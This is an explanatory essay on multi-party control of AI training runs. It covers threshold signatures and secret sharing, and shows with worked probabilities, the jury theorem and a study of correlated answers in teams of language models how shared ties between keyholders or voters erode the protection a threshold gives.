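# Correlated Capture and the Independence of Keyholders in Multi-Party Control

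## What is multi-party control, and when are keyholders independent?

Multi-party control requires several people or bodies, called keyholders, to approve an act, so that none of them can carry it out alone. For example, a data centre's chips might stay idle until five of nine named keyholders have used their cryptographic keys to approve a very large AI training run. A company director who wanted to start the run early would have to persuade five keyholders, whereas in an ordinary data centre the director could order it alone.

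Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a proposal to share the "start switch" for risky runs among several parties, and they call the idea speculative. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype and put the idea in the lowest of four feasibility classes.

Similar locks exist for other acts. Sastry and colleagues cite as precedent the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to unlock a weapon. The reasoning is much the same everywhere. If one person is corrupt, careless or frightened, the others can still refuse. But five people are harder to win over than one only if winning over the first does not also win over others. People with different names and titles may have the same boss, depend on the same grant or trust the same piece of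 software, and then one party may get several approvals with little more effort than it takes to get one.

### Thresholds, and two ways to enforce them

The rule that any five of the nine are enough is a threshold, written 5-of-9, or m-of-n in general. A clerk could enforce it by counting signatures, but could then start the run alone by miscounting. Cryptographers instead look for ways to make the act impossible until m keyholders take part.

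Ordinary padlocks can do this, but it takes an absurd number of them. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them, but no five, can open the cabinet. The solution needs 462 locks, one for each possible group of five. Nobody in the group can open its lock, but every other scientist can. Each scientist therefore carries 252 keys, one for each group that leaves them out. By the same calculation, the data centre's 5-of-9 rule would take 126 locks and 70 keys per person.

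A multisignature implements multi-party control with digital signatures. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it against the matching public key, and nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. In the simplest version, each of the nine keyholders makes a pair of keys, and the data centre's hardware stores the nine public keys and starts a run once it has five valid signatures on the same request. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the trivial scheme and note that Bitcoin users rely on it widely. The multisignature gets larger and takes longer to check as the number of signers grows, but it identifies everyone who signed. If a bank transfer that needs approval from three of five executives turns out to be fraudulent, the signatures identify the three who approved it.

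Secret sharing starts from a single key and splits it into pieces. Shamir's method rests on a piece of school geometry. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general m points fix one polynomial of degree m−1, that is, one curve whose equation goes up to x to the power m−1. To share a secret number among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. With a secret of 7 and a slope of 3, the line passes through 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3, and each person receives one of those points. Any two people can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone is stuck: for every possible secret there is exactly one line that joins it to that person's point, and since the dealer picked the slope at random, no secret is likelier than another. (Shamir does the sums with remainders after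 division by a prime number, which keeps the set of possible secrets finite and makes "no likelier than another" exact.)

In a 5-of-9 scheme, the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree four and hands out nine points on it. Any five points are enough to recover the key, but four reveal nothing about it, however much computing power their holder has.

Plain secret sharing is vulnerable when the key is used. Ordinary signing software needs the whole key, so somebody has to assemble it, and whoever controls the machine at that moment controls the key. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a survey for the US standards agency NIST, describe how threshold cryptography avoids this step. Each keyholder computes a partial signature from one piece of the key, and the partial signatures combine into a full signature without anyone assembling the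 key. Standards for this are still some way off. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on candidate schemes for four days between 30 September and 13 October 2026.

Both methods still rely on trusted parties. Brandão and colleagues list helpers such as the dealer, who splits the key, and the combiner, who joins the partial results, and note that these helpers usually do not count among the n. In some schemes, the keyholders create the pieces together, without a dealer. The hardware that checks approvals at the data centre is another helper, and anyone who can rewrite its software can act without the keyholders' approval.

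The two methods also leave different evidence after a failure. A signature made with pieces of one shared key can hide both the threshold and the signers, so an attacker can't learn from it how many keyholders to target, and investigators can't learn who signed. If five keyholders approve a run that they should have refused, the list of those five is the first clue to what connected them. Boneh and Komlo propose a signature that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a separate tracing key identify them.

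### Wrongful approval and blocking

A threshold can fail in two ways. In a wrongful approval, a run starts that should not have. A party that controls m keyholders can always cause this, because it has every approval the hardware requires. In blocking, a legitimate run cannot start. This happens when at least n−m+1 keyholders refuse, cannot reach their keys or have lost them, because at most m−1 then remain. Under the 5-of-9 rule, m and n−m+1 are both five.

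In an m-of-n rule, the number of keyholders who must be captured for a wrongful approval and the number whose absence blocks a run always add up to n+1, so for a given n, better protection against one failure means worse protection against the other. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a wrongful approval takes seven captured keyholders, but three absentees can block the run. Under a 9-of-9 rule, every keyholder has a veto. Shamir thought that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group, and recommended n = 2m−1 for guarding a key, as in 5-of-9, where the key survives the loss of any four pieces and stays secret if any four are stolen. Sastry and colleagues argue that sharing control over starting an AI compute run makes it harder for a lone actor to do something reckless, but may also concentrate enormous power in each party that can veto it.

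Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold means higher security. In their example, a signing key is split into three pieces and all three are needed to sign. An attacker who steals two pieces learns nothing about the key, but any one party can stop all signing by not responding. With a low threshold, each extra keyholder gives a thief another target. If a thief has a 10% chance of success against each of nine independent keyholders, the chance of compromising at least two is about 23%. A 2-of-9 rule would then protect less well against theft than a single keyholder, whom the thief would compromise only 10% of the time.

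The five keyholders whose failures are enough to defeat the system need not all fail in the same way. Four corrupt keyholders and a fifth who honestly misjudges the danger can start a run that should not start. Four who refuse on instruction and a fifth who has forgotten a password can stop a good one. Ansari lists as an open question what the system should do when a keyholder does not respond. If silence counts as refusal, an attacker can block a run by keeping people offline. If it counts as consent after a deadline, an attacker can get a run wrongly approved in the same way.

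### How a keyholder falls

Capture means gaining control of a keyholder's approval. The capturer may be a company, a state, a criminal group or one determined person. Shamir considered sabotage, betrayal, human error and computer break-ins as threats to a key. People and institutions can be captured in more varied ways, which differ in how much the keyholder knows about the capture.

In some forms of capture, the keyholder cooperates knowingly. A capturer may buy the firm that employs the keyholder and issue instructions, obtain a legal order, or threaten, pay or persuade the keyholder. A deceived keyholder also signs, but believes the request is a different or harmless one. Thieves have used deception this way against cryptocurrency firms. A thief who copies the key needs no cooperation, and its owner may believe for months that it is safe.

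The route also affects which of the two failures is possible. A thief with a copied key gains an approval but cannot block anything with it, because the owner can still sign. A court that seizes a key card may be able to stop the owner from approving but not approve anything itself, if the card does not work without the owner's password. Orders, threats and money can make a keyholder either approve or refuse.

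The right defence also depends on how a keyholder might be compromised. An attacker can collect stolen pieces of a shared key unnoticed over years. Shamir's remedy is to issue new pieces, using points on a fresh curve with the same secret, because pieces from different issues cannot be combined. This works well against theft but not against an employer or a court, whose power over the keyholder extends to the new piece as soon as it arrives.

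### Three meanings of independence

Shamir proved that when five pieces are needed to reconstruct a secret, four reveal nothing about it. The proof does not cover how hard it is for one party to get five pieces, and he touches on that question only in saying that threshold schemes suit "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Brandão and colleagues come closer to defining independence when they write of components with independent modes of compromise, meaning for instance that an attacker needs a different method for each, but they have machines in mind. When applied to human keyholders, "independent" can refer to at least three conditions, and people who use the word seldom make clear which one they mean.

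The first is that the keyholders have no common control, meaning that no single party can itself decide two or more of the approvals. An employer that has the right to instruct keyholders on its staff has common control over them, and so does a company that stores several keyholders' private keys on its own servers and could sign with them.

Having no common pressure is a separate condition, which requires that no single party can penalize two or more keyholders for an answer it dislikes. A foundation that can end a keyholder's grant exerts pressure, and so does a state that can fine or imprison them. The keyholder still decides, and may resist and accept the penalty.

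Keyholders can also lack a common source of error, meaning no single mistake, falsehood or defect would mislead several of them or expose several of their keys. Colleagues who trained together may share a blind spot, keyholders who use the same model of signing device share its flaws, and those who read the same safety report are all exposed to any errors in it.

A group can meet any of these conditions and fail the others. Two professors at different universities have no common controller, but if both depend on grants from one foundation, the foundation can pressure them both. Two strangers on different continents may store their keys with the same hosting company, which could sign for both without pressuring either. Three reviewers inside one firm are under common control, but if they use separate data and methods, their honest mistakes may seldom coincide. As long as the firm doesn't interfere,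 they could well catch more problems than three outsiders who all rely on one summary.

With AI compute, multi-party control may itself give outside keyholders a common source of information. Sastry and colleagues point out that people who vote on a training run need to know its relevant features, some of which are commercially sensitive, so someone must carefully limit what is shared. All nine keyholders would then probably receive the same trimmed file. Even if they had nine different employers, funders and governments, and nobody had captured any of them, they could all approve a dangerous run because the file left something out.

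In practice the three conditions overlap. An employer that can instruct its staff can usually also dismiss them, and people who work in one office pick up each other's assumptions. Distinguishing the conditions still matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing two of the firm's reviewers with outsiders loosens the firm's control, but the reviewers would still all rely on the same safety report.

### Nine keyholders

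The table shows the overlaps in an invented group of nine keyholders that needs five approvals to act. "Separate" means that no other keyholder on the list has the same employer or funder.

| Keyholder | Employer | Funder | Country whose law reaches the keyholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Firm X | separate | P |
| K2 | Firm X | separate | P |
| K3 | Firm X | separate | P |
| K4 | Firm Y | separate | P |
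| K5 | Firm Y | Funder F | P |
| K6 | separate | Funder F | P |
| K7 | separate | Funder F | Q |
| K8 | separate | Funder F | Q |
| K9 | separate | separate | R |

The group looks fairly safe by employer, since firm X employs three of the nine keyholders and firm Y two. Funder F pays four, one short of the five needed to approve a run. Six are subject to country P's law. If P's government could order those six to approve, and they obeyed, it could start the run without anyone else. It could also block any run by ordering them to refuse, because K7, K8 and K9 cannot supply five approvals. The table does not show whether P's law would permit such orders.

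K1 and K9 have no tie in any column, but the table has no column for sources of error. If both rely on the same laboratory's safety report to judge training runs, one false figure in it could lead both to approve a run.

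## How much safety does a threshold lose when keyholders can fall together?

The arithmetic of a threshold is simplest when keyholders fall independently, meaning that the capture of one makes the capture of another neither more nor less likely. Suppose each of n keyholders has the same chance p of falling within a year. A particular set of k keyholders falls, while the other n−k hold out, with probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If C(n,k) stands for the number of different sets of k in a group of n, the chance that exactly k keyholders fall is

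C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Summing this binomial formula over every k from m to n gives the chance that a capturer ends the year with at least m approvals.

If p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk under the 5-of-9 rule can be calculated as follows. There are 126 possible sets of five keyholders, and each has a chance of 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%, of being exactly the set that falls. Together, these chances add up to 0.083%. The chance that exactly six fall adds 0.006%, and the chance that seven or more fall adds 0.0003%, for a total of about 0.09%, or one in 1,120. A lone keyholder would fall one year in ten, so the threshold cuts the risk more than a hundredfold. Nearly all of that gain comes from multiplying five 10% chances together, which is valid only if the keyholders are independent.

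### One event that takes everyone

Engineers at nuclear power plants have the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails one time in a hundred, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But the pumps may come from one manufacturer, and the same crew may service them, so a shared defect or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable all three.

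The beta-factor model, which the engineer Fleming devised, accounts for this by splitting each part's failure probability into two portions. A fraction β comes from common causes that disable the whole group at once, and the rest comes from failures of that part alone. If β is 10%, the three pumps fail together about one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as the independent calculation gives.

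If the nine keyholders instead have a β of 0.2 and the same overall 10% chance of falling, there is a 2% chance (0.2 × 10%) each year of an event that takes all nine, such as the theft of keys through a flaw in a signing device that they all use. In the other 98% of years, keyholders fall independently, each with a chance of 8/98, or about 8.2%, which keeps each one's total risk at 10%. The binomial formula then gives a 0.034% chance that five or more fall. The total is 2% + 0.98 × 0.034%, or about 2.03%, which is 23 times the figure for independent keyholders.

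The shared event accounts for nearly all of the 2.03%, and enlarging the group does nothing about it:

| Approval rule | Keyholders independent | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.47% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.089% | 2.03% |
| 8-of-15 | 0.0034% | 2.001% |

Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since an event that compromises every keyholder also satisfies a 9-of-9 rule. In this model the risk can't drop below β × p. A single keyholder has a risk of p, so sharing control can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1/β, which is five here. Getting below 2% requires removing the common cause or making it rarer.

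The beta-factor model is still the default for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on it less. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), plant operators have mostly moved to other models, though the beta factor remains useful when data are scarce. Its weakness is that it covers only failures of one part alone or of the whole group, and leaves out failures of several parts but not all.

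The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, which fill that gap. Analysts count past failure events in groups of, say, three pumps and calculate what share disabled one pump, two, or all three. This takes a long record of failures, which the nuclear industry has and keyholder groups do not. The β of 0.2 used here is therefore a guess, as any other value would be.

The NRC's records also show that a common cause can affect equipment that was deliberately varied. Some reactors drive some of their backup feedwater pumps with electric motors and others with steam turbines, so that one fault should not stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in pumps of both types.

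### When a firm or a country falls

Most ties connect only some of the keyholders. Suppose now that the nine keyholders in the invented group work for six employers. X employs three of them, Y employs two, and the other four employ one each. Each employer has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and if it is captured, so are all its keyholders. A capturer can then get five approvals in three ways.

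- Both X and Y fall, which gives exactly five. The chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.
- X falls, Y does not, and at least two of the four lone keyholders fall. The chance of at least two out of four is 5.23%, so this adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.23% = 0.47%.
- Y falls, X does not, and at least three of the four fall. That adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.37% = 0.03%.

The sum is about 1.5%. Because two firms employ five of the keyholders between them, the group is about 17 times as likely to be captured as a group of nine independent people.

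The same method works for funders. Whoever captures funder F gets four approvals and needs only one more from the other five keyholders. At least one of those five falls 41% of the time, so the chance of the group falling this way is 10% × 41%, or 4.1%. The group could also fall without F if all five others fell, but the chance of that is only about one in 100,000. For countries, the group falls exactly when P does, which is 10% of the time, because the six keyholders under P's law are enough by themselves and the other three are too few.

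| Keyholders who fall together | Chance that at least five fall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| Those with the same employer | 1.5% |
| Those with the same funder | 4.1% |
| Those under the same country's law | 10% |

In every row, each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured, so an inspector who examined the nine one at a time, however carefully, could not tell the top row from the bottom one. Yet in the bottom row, nine people protect the data centre no better than one. Blocking under the 5-of-9 rule also takes five keyholders, so the same percentages apply to a capturer who wants to stop a run, provided the method of capture can make keyholders refuse.

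### When falling together does no harm

Shared ties reduce safety in these examples because each keyholder is unlikely to fall. In an average year fewer than one of the nine does, so if they fall independently, the capturer gets five only by coincidence. When each keyholder is more likely than not to fall, ties make capture less likely. If p is 60%, nine independent keyholders supply at least five approvals 73% of the time, compared with 60% for nine who always fall together. At p = 50%, both groups fail half the time.

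When the threshold is low, correlation between keyholders can also make theft less likely. Under a 2-of-9 rule, a thief has a 23% chance of success if the keyholders are independent, but only 10% if either all nine are captured or none are.

Under strict rules, ties between keyholders can reduce the disruption caused by honest absences. If each keyholder is independently unreachable one day in ten, a 9-of-9 rule blocks runs on 61% of days because at least one person is missing. If all nine work in one office that closes one day in ten, runs are blocked on only 10% of days. But anyone who takes over the office gets all nine approvals at once.

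### Do separate people make separate mistakes?

People who have never met can easily seem independent. Some software engineers relied on this independence in N-version programming, in which several programmers or teams each write a version of the same program from one specification. The system runs the versions side by side and uses the majority output. The engineers hoped that separate authors would make unrelated mistakes, so that the majority would almost always be right.

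Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out shared faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

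Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. The difference is far too large to be chance, since the test statistic was about 100 and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

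Distance gave little protection, since Irvine and Virginia are some 3,000 miles apart, yet all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged, so a clearer one would probably not have helped much. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, attributes such failures partly to ambiguous specifications.

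Programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson later found that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the programs. One explanation they had offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, that each programmer independently has a 50% chance of getting a hard case wrong, and that nobody errs on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of cases. Two programs fail together on 0.25% of cases, which is 100 times the 0.0025% that comes from multiplying 0.5% by itself.

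Majority voting still reduced failures. An average program failed about 700 times in a million, while an average trio voting by majority failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the trio would have failed about once. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that also found useful gains from voting even though failures were not independent.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said the programs were small, the programmers were students with no prescribed development method, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their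 own six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They objected that the six-version study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. They thought its 64-page specification, which fixed many of the algorithms, left less room for variety than their own six-page one.

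A simpler reason to discount the six-version result is that the study ran its programs on only 1,000 simulated cases. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of programs failed together 13 times in a million cases. Six programs make 15 pairs, so at that rate 1,000 cases would produce about 0.2 joint failures. The study would probably have produced none even if its programs had been as prone to fail together as Knight and Leveson's.

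*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* provides better evidence. It reports a NASA-led project that tested 20 program versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the project used a development method close to the one their critics favoured, Kelly took part, and the results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. The objection about students remains open, since all these experiments used them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set, and said only that people should not assume independence when calculating how safe a critical system is.

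The experiment studied honest errors, so it is relevant to keyholders who all misjudge the same training run, but it does not show how often bribes or court orders reach several people at once. It does show that separate authorship is weak evidence of independence, and that it took a lot of testing to find this out. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. Independence is even harder to test for keyholder groups. If the 0.09% figure were right, a group would be captured about once in 1,100 years, which is too rare to check by observation.

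### A capturer who chooses

Rare coincidences matter much more when somebody is looking for them. Knight and Leveson drew their radar cases at random, but an enemy who knew the two cases on which eight programs failed could arrange for the radar to receive those echoes every time.

A capturer chooses its targets, but a model that gives each keyholder a 10% chance of capture treats them as random. The capturer looks for the cheapest sufficient coalition, meaning the least expensive set of people or organisations that together yield m approvals. Suppose five approvals are needed from nine keyholders, five of whom would each sell theirs for $1 million and four for $100 million. The average price is $45 million, but the capturer can buy the five approvals it needs for $5 million. If all nine charged $10 million, the average would be far lower, but five approvals would cost $50 million.

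If the nine keyholders were unconnected, a capturer would have to win over five people. In the invented group, two firms are enough, or funder F and one other person, or the government of P alone. The 10% chance means little for that government. If its law lets it order approvals, the outcome depends on whether it wants to.

Some models leave out correlation between keyholders by design. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, a forum post from October 2025, sets out how to choose a threshold that balances the risk of theft against the owner's risk of being locked out, and treats the identities of the stolen keys as irrelevant. In a 3-of-5 scheme, keys 1, 2 and 4 open the wallet just as well as keys 3, 4 and 5, but one set can take an attacker more effort to steal than the other. Among the nine keyholders, K1 to K5 have two employers between them, while K1, K4, K6, K7 and K9 have five.

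If keyholders fall independently, enlarging a group from 5-of-9 to 8-of-15 cuts the risk about 26-fold. Against a capturer who chooses which keyholders to target, the larger group helps only if the easiest coalition that meets the threshold becomes harder to capture. If all six new keyholders live in country P, its law reaches twelve of the fifteen, and its government can still meet the threshold alone.

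Capture also becomes more likely when a thief can collect keys over time. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of copying any given key, that nobody notices, and that the copies stay valid. After ten years, the thief has a 65% chance of holding any given key and an 83% chance of holding at least five of the nine. Replacing all the keys every year, a version of Shamir's remedy, cuts the ten-year risk to about 0.9%.

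Choosing whom to target is also risky for the capturer, because any approach to a keyholder may fail and be reported. Someone who tries to bribe five people in turn, each of whom accepts with probability 10% and otherwise calls the police, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The binomial formula gives a much higher chance, 0.09%, because it in effect assumes the capturer can try all nine without consequences. Shared ties remove some of this risk too, since a company that hosts five keyholders' keys need not approach any of them.

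## Does adding decision-makers help when their judgements are correlated?

Keyholders can misjudge a training run even if nobody has captured them. One reason to have nine keyholders is that a group might make fewer honest mistakes than one person. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

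Condorcet considered an odd number of voters who decide by majority between two answers, one of them right. The voters judge independently, and each has the same chance, above 50%, of picking the right answer. Under these assumptions a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and more than 99.99% with 101.

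As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right because of the law of large numbers. On average 70% of the votes are right, and the actual share tends to be closer to 70% in larger groups. Its typical deviation, called the standard deviation, is about 15 percentage points for nine voters, 5 for a hundred and 1.5 for nine hundred. A majority errs only when the share drops below 50%, 20 points under its average, and that almost never happens in a large group.

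Mathematicians already knew this law in 1785, so Condorcet's new contribution, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), was the claim that accuracy rises with group size. When two voters join a group of nine, they can change the result only if the nine split five to four and both newcomers side with the four. If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, a five-to-four majority for the right answer is 7/3 times as common as one for the wrong answer. But the newcomers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong only 9% of the time, so they correct a wrong decision more than twice as often as they overturn a right one.

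The voters need not be equally competent. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) review the theorem's variants in *More, better or different?* and note that it still holds if average competence stays at some fixed level above 50%. Below 50%, adding independent voters makes the majority less reliable, and nine who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only 27% of the time. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proves that large groups almost surely fail to become reliable if their members' competence is scattered around an average of 50%. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore needs some evidence that the voters are, on average, right more than half the time.

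### What a correlated vote is worth

Independence is the assumption that real groups break most easily. To calculate what its loss costs, count each right vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. The variance of one vote, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1−p). If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the covariance of each pair is ρp(1−p). The variance of the number of right votes adds up n variances and n(n−1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

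n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·ρ·p(1−p) = n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes, which is p(1−p)/n times the bracket. For independent voters the bracket equals 1. Correlated voters have the same variance as a smaller independent group, whose size is

n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

This is the effective number. Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect and usually credit it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. They use it because interviewing ten neighbours yields less information than interviewing ten strangers.

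With a correlation of ρ = 0.2, nine voters are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. As the number of voters grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is five at this correlation.

A normal approximation estimates majority accuracy from the effective number by replacing the true distribution of the share of right votes with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. For a huge crowd with p = 70% and ρ = 0.2, the curve has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of √(0.21/5), or about 20 points. About 84% of the curve lies above 50%, so accuracy levels off near 84% as the crowd grows. Nine voters with the same p and ρ reach 79%, compared with 90% if they were independent.

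### Same correlation, different results

These accuracies are approximate because the correlation between pairs of voters does not determine how accurate the whole group is. Take voters who are each right 70% of the time with ρ = 0.2. Suppose that on a fifth of questions they all copy one source, itself right 70% of the time, and otherwise judge independently, much as in the beta-factor model of nuclear failures. A very large group is then right on all the questions its members judge independently and on 70% of those where they copy, or 94% overall.

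Boland, Proschan and Tong published a different model in 1989. An opinion leader, who doesn't vote, forms a view that is as likely to be right as anyone else's. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, expresses the leader's influence as a correlation. Two votes are linked only when both voters follow the leader, which happens with probability π², so the correlation is exactly ρ = π². Even a correlation of 0.04 means that each voter follows the leader one time in five.

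At ρ = 0.2 the voters follow the leader 45% of the time. In a very large crowd, about 83% vote correctly when the leader is right and about 39% when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore always sides with the leader, and the crowd is right 70% of the time, the same as one person.

| Group, each voter right 70% of the time | Nine voters | Huge crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 100% |
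| ρ = 0.2, all copy one source on a fifth of questions | 86% | 94% |
| ρ = 0.2, normal approximation | 79% | 84% |
| ρ = 0.2, opinion leader | 77% | 70% |

In the leader model, nine voters do better than a million. When the leader is wrong, a majority of the nine is still right by luck about a quarter of the time, but a majority of the million almost never is.

A very large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader only if p(1−π) is above one half. For p = 70%, that requires π below 29% or, using Karge's conversion, ρ below 0.082. Below that limit, the crowd's accuracy again approaches 100% as it grows.

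Krishna Ladha had asked in 1992 how much correlation the theorem tolerates wherever the correlation comes from. As Arrhenius and Markström restate his result, the chance of a right majority is at least

d² / (d² + σ²)

where d is the expected number of right votes minus n/2, and σ² is the variance of that number. The guarantee is weak for small groups, since for nine independent voters it promises 63% and the truth is 90%. For a huge crowd with p = 70% it promises 95% if the average correlation is 0.01, but only 49% if it is 0.2. The promise approaches 100% only if the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

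When each voter is right 70% of the time, Ladha's formula guarantees that a very large crowd does at least as well as a single voter if ρ is no higher than 0.082. The leader model gives the same limit because the formula has to hold for the worst arrangement of votes that a given correlation allows, and that arrangement is a leader with just enough influence to swing the crowd. The limit rises with voter accuracy, from about 0.03 when each voter is right 60% of the time to about 0.2 when each is right 90% of the time.

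Negative correlation, where one voter's mistake makes another's less likely, improves a group's decisions. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which exactly a bare majority of members, chosen at random each time, votes correctly. With nine members, each is right only 56% of the time, yet the majority is always right. Because the number of correct votes never varies, σ² is zero and Ladha's formula gives 100%, although Arrhenius and Markström present the example as a case where his guarantee fails.

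### Independent given what?

Voters who never meet can still have correlated votes, because the same things influence them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind the opinions. In their view, one has to ask whether votes are independent once the right answer and all the common causes are fixed, including the shared evidence, the leader everyone listened to and the circumstances of the vote. The remaining influences, such as each person's private reasoning, can plausibly be independent. For nine keyholders who read the same safety report, this means asking whether their votes are independent given that report.

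Holding the report fixed may make the keyholders' votes independent, but it weakens the assumption that each keyholder is right more than half the time. A keyholder who is right 70% of the time across all reports may be right less than half the time when the report is misleading. Averaging over all reports avoids this problem, but the votes are then correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

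Suppose all the keyholders read the same report. Five reports in six are sound and give each reader an 80% chance of being right, while the sixth is misleading and leaves a 20% chance. Each keyholder is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine is right 82% of the time, but adding more keyholders never raises this above about 83%, because a large group that reads a misleading report is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem's near-certainty therefore no longer holds, and a large group is right only about as often as its shared evidence points most members the right way. Knight and Leveson's programmers, who never conferred but made mistakes on the same hard cases, show how this can happen without a leader.

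### Teams of language models

Researchers can measure effective numbers precisely for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same group. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to thirty copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 724 college-level multiple-choice questions, 1,017 arithmetic word problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's. Depending on the arrangement, the copies revised after seeing their teammates' answers, their own previous answer presented as a teammate's, or teammates' answers to unrelated questions. The last two arrangements were controls to separate the effect of debate from the effect of trying again.

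Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly report how varied the answers were, on a scale from 1, when all thirty copies agree, to 30, when all differ. This is not quite the quantity in the jury theorem, because thirty different wrong answers would score 30. They also report the correlation between copies in whether they answer correctly. The lower row for each task comes from applying the effective-number formula to that correlation.

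| Thirty copies of one model | Measure | Saw teammates' answers | Saw own answer | Saw unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College questions | Variety of answers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| | Effective number | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic | Variety of answers | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| | Effective number | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Science questions | Variety of answers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| | Effective number | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

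Measured by correctness, thirty copies were never equivalent to more than 1.5 independent ones. On the arithmetic problems, copies working separately produced many different answers, but most of that variety came from different mistakes. Trying again raised accuracy on these problems from about 10% to 28%, and debate did no better, at 26%.

Debate was not the main cause of the correlation. On the college questions, the correlation was already 0.96 before the copies exchanged anything, as expected from copies of the same model. When Bertalanič and Fortuna controlled for how hard each question was in the first round, the final correlation fell to 0.74 for copies that debated and to 0.04 for copies that saw unrelated answers.

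Teams with equal shares of three developers' models gave slightly more varied answers, raising the measure from 1.1 to 1.3 on the college questions and from 1.8 to about 2.3 on arithmetic. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's fits, mixing models raised the ceiling to between 1.8 and 2.9 but did not remove it, although they present mixed teams as the way to escape it. Their main experiments used small models, and the ceiling was even lower for a version of Qwen more than four times as large.

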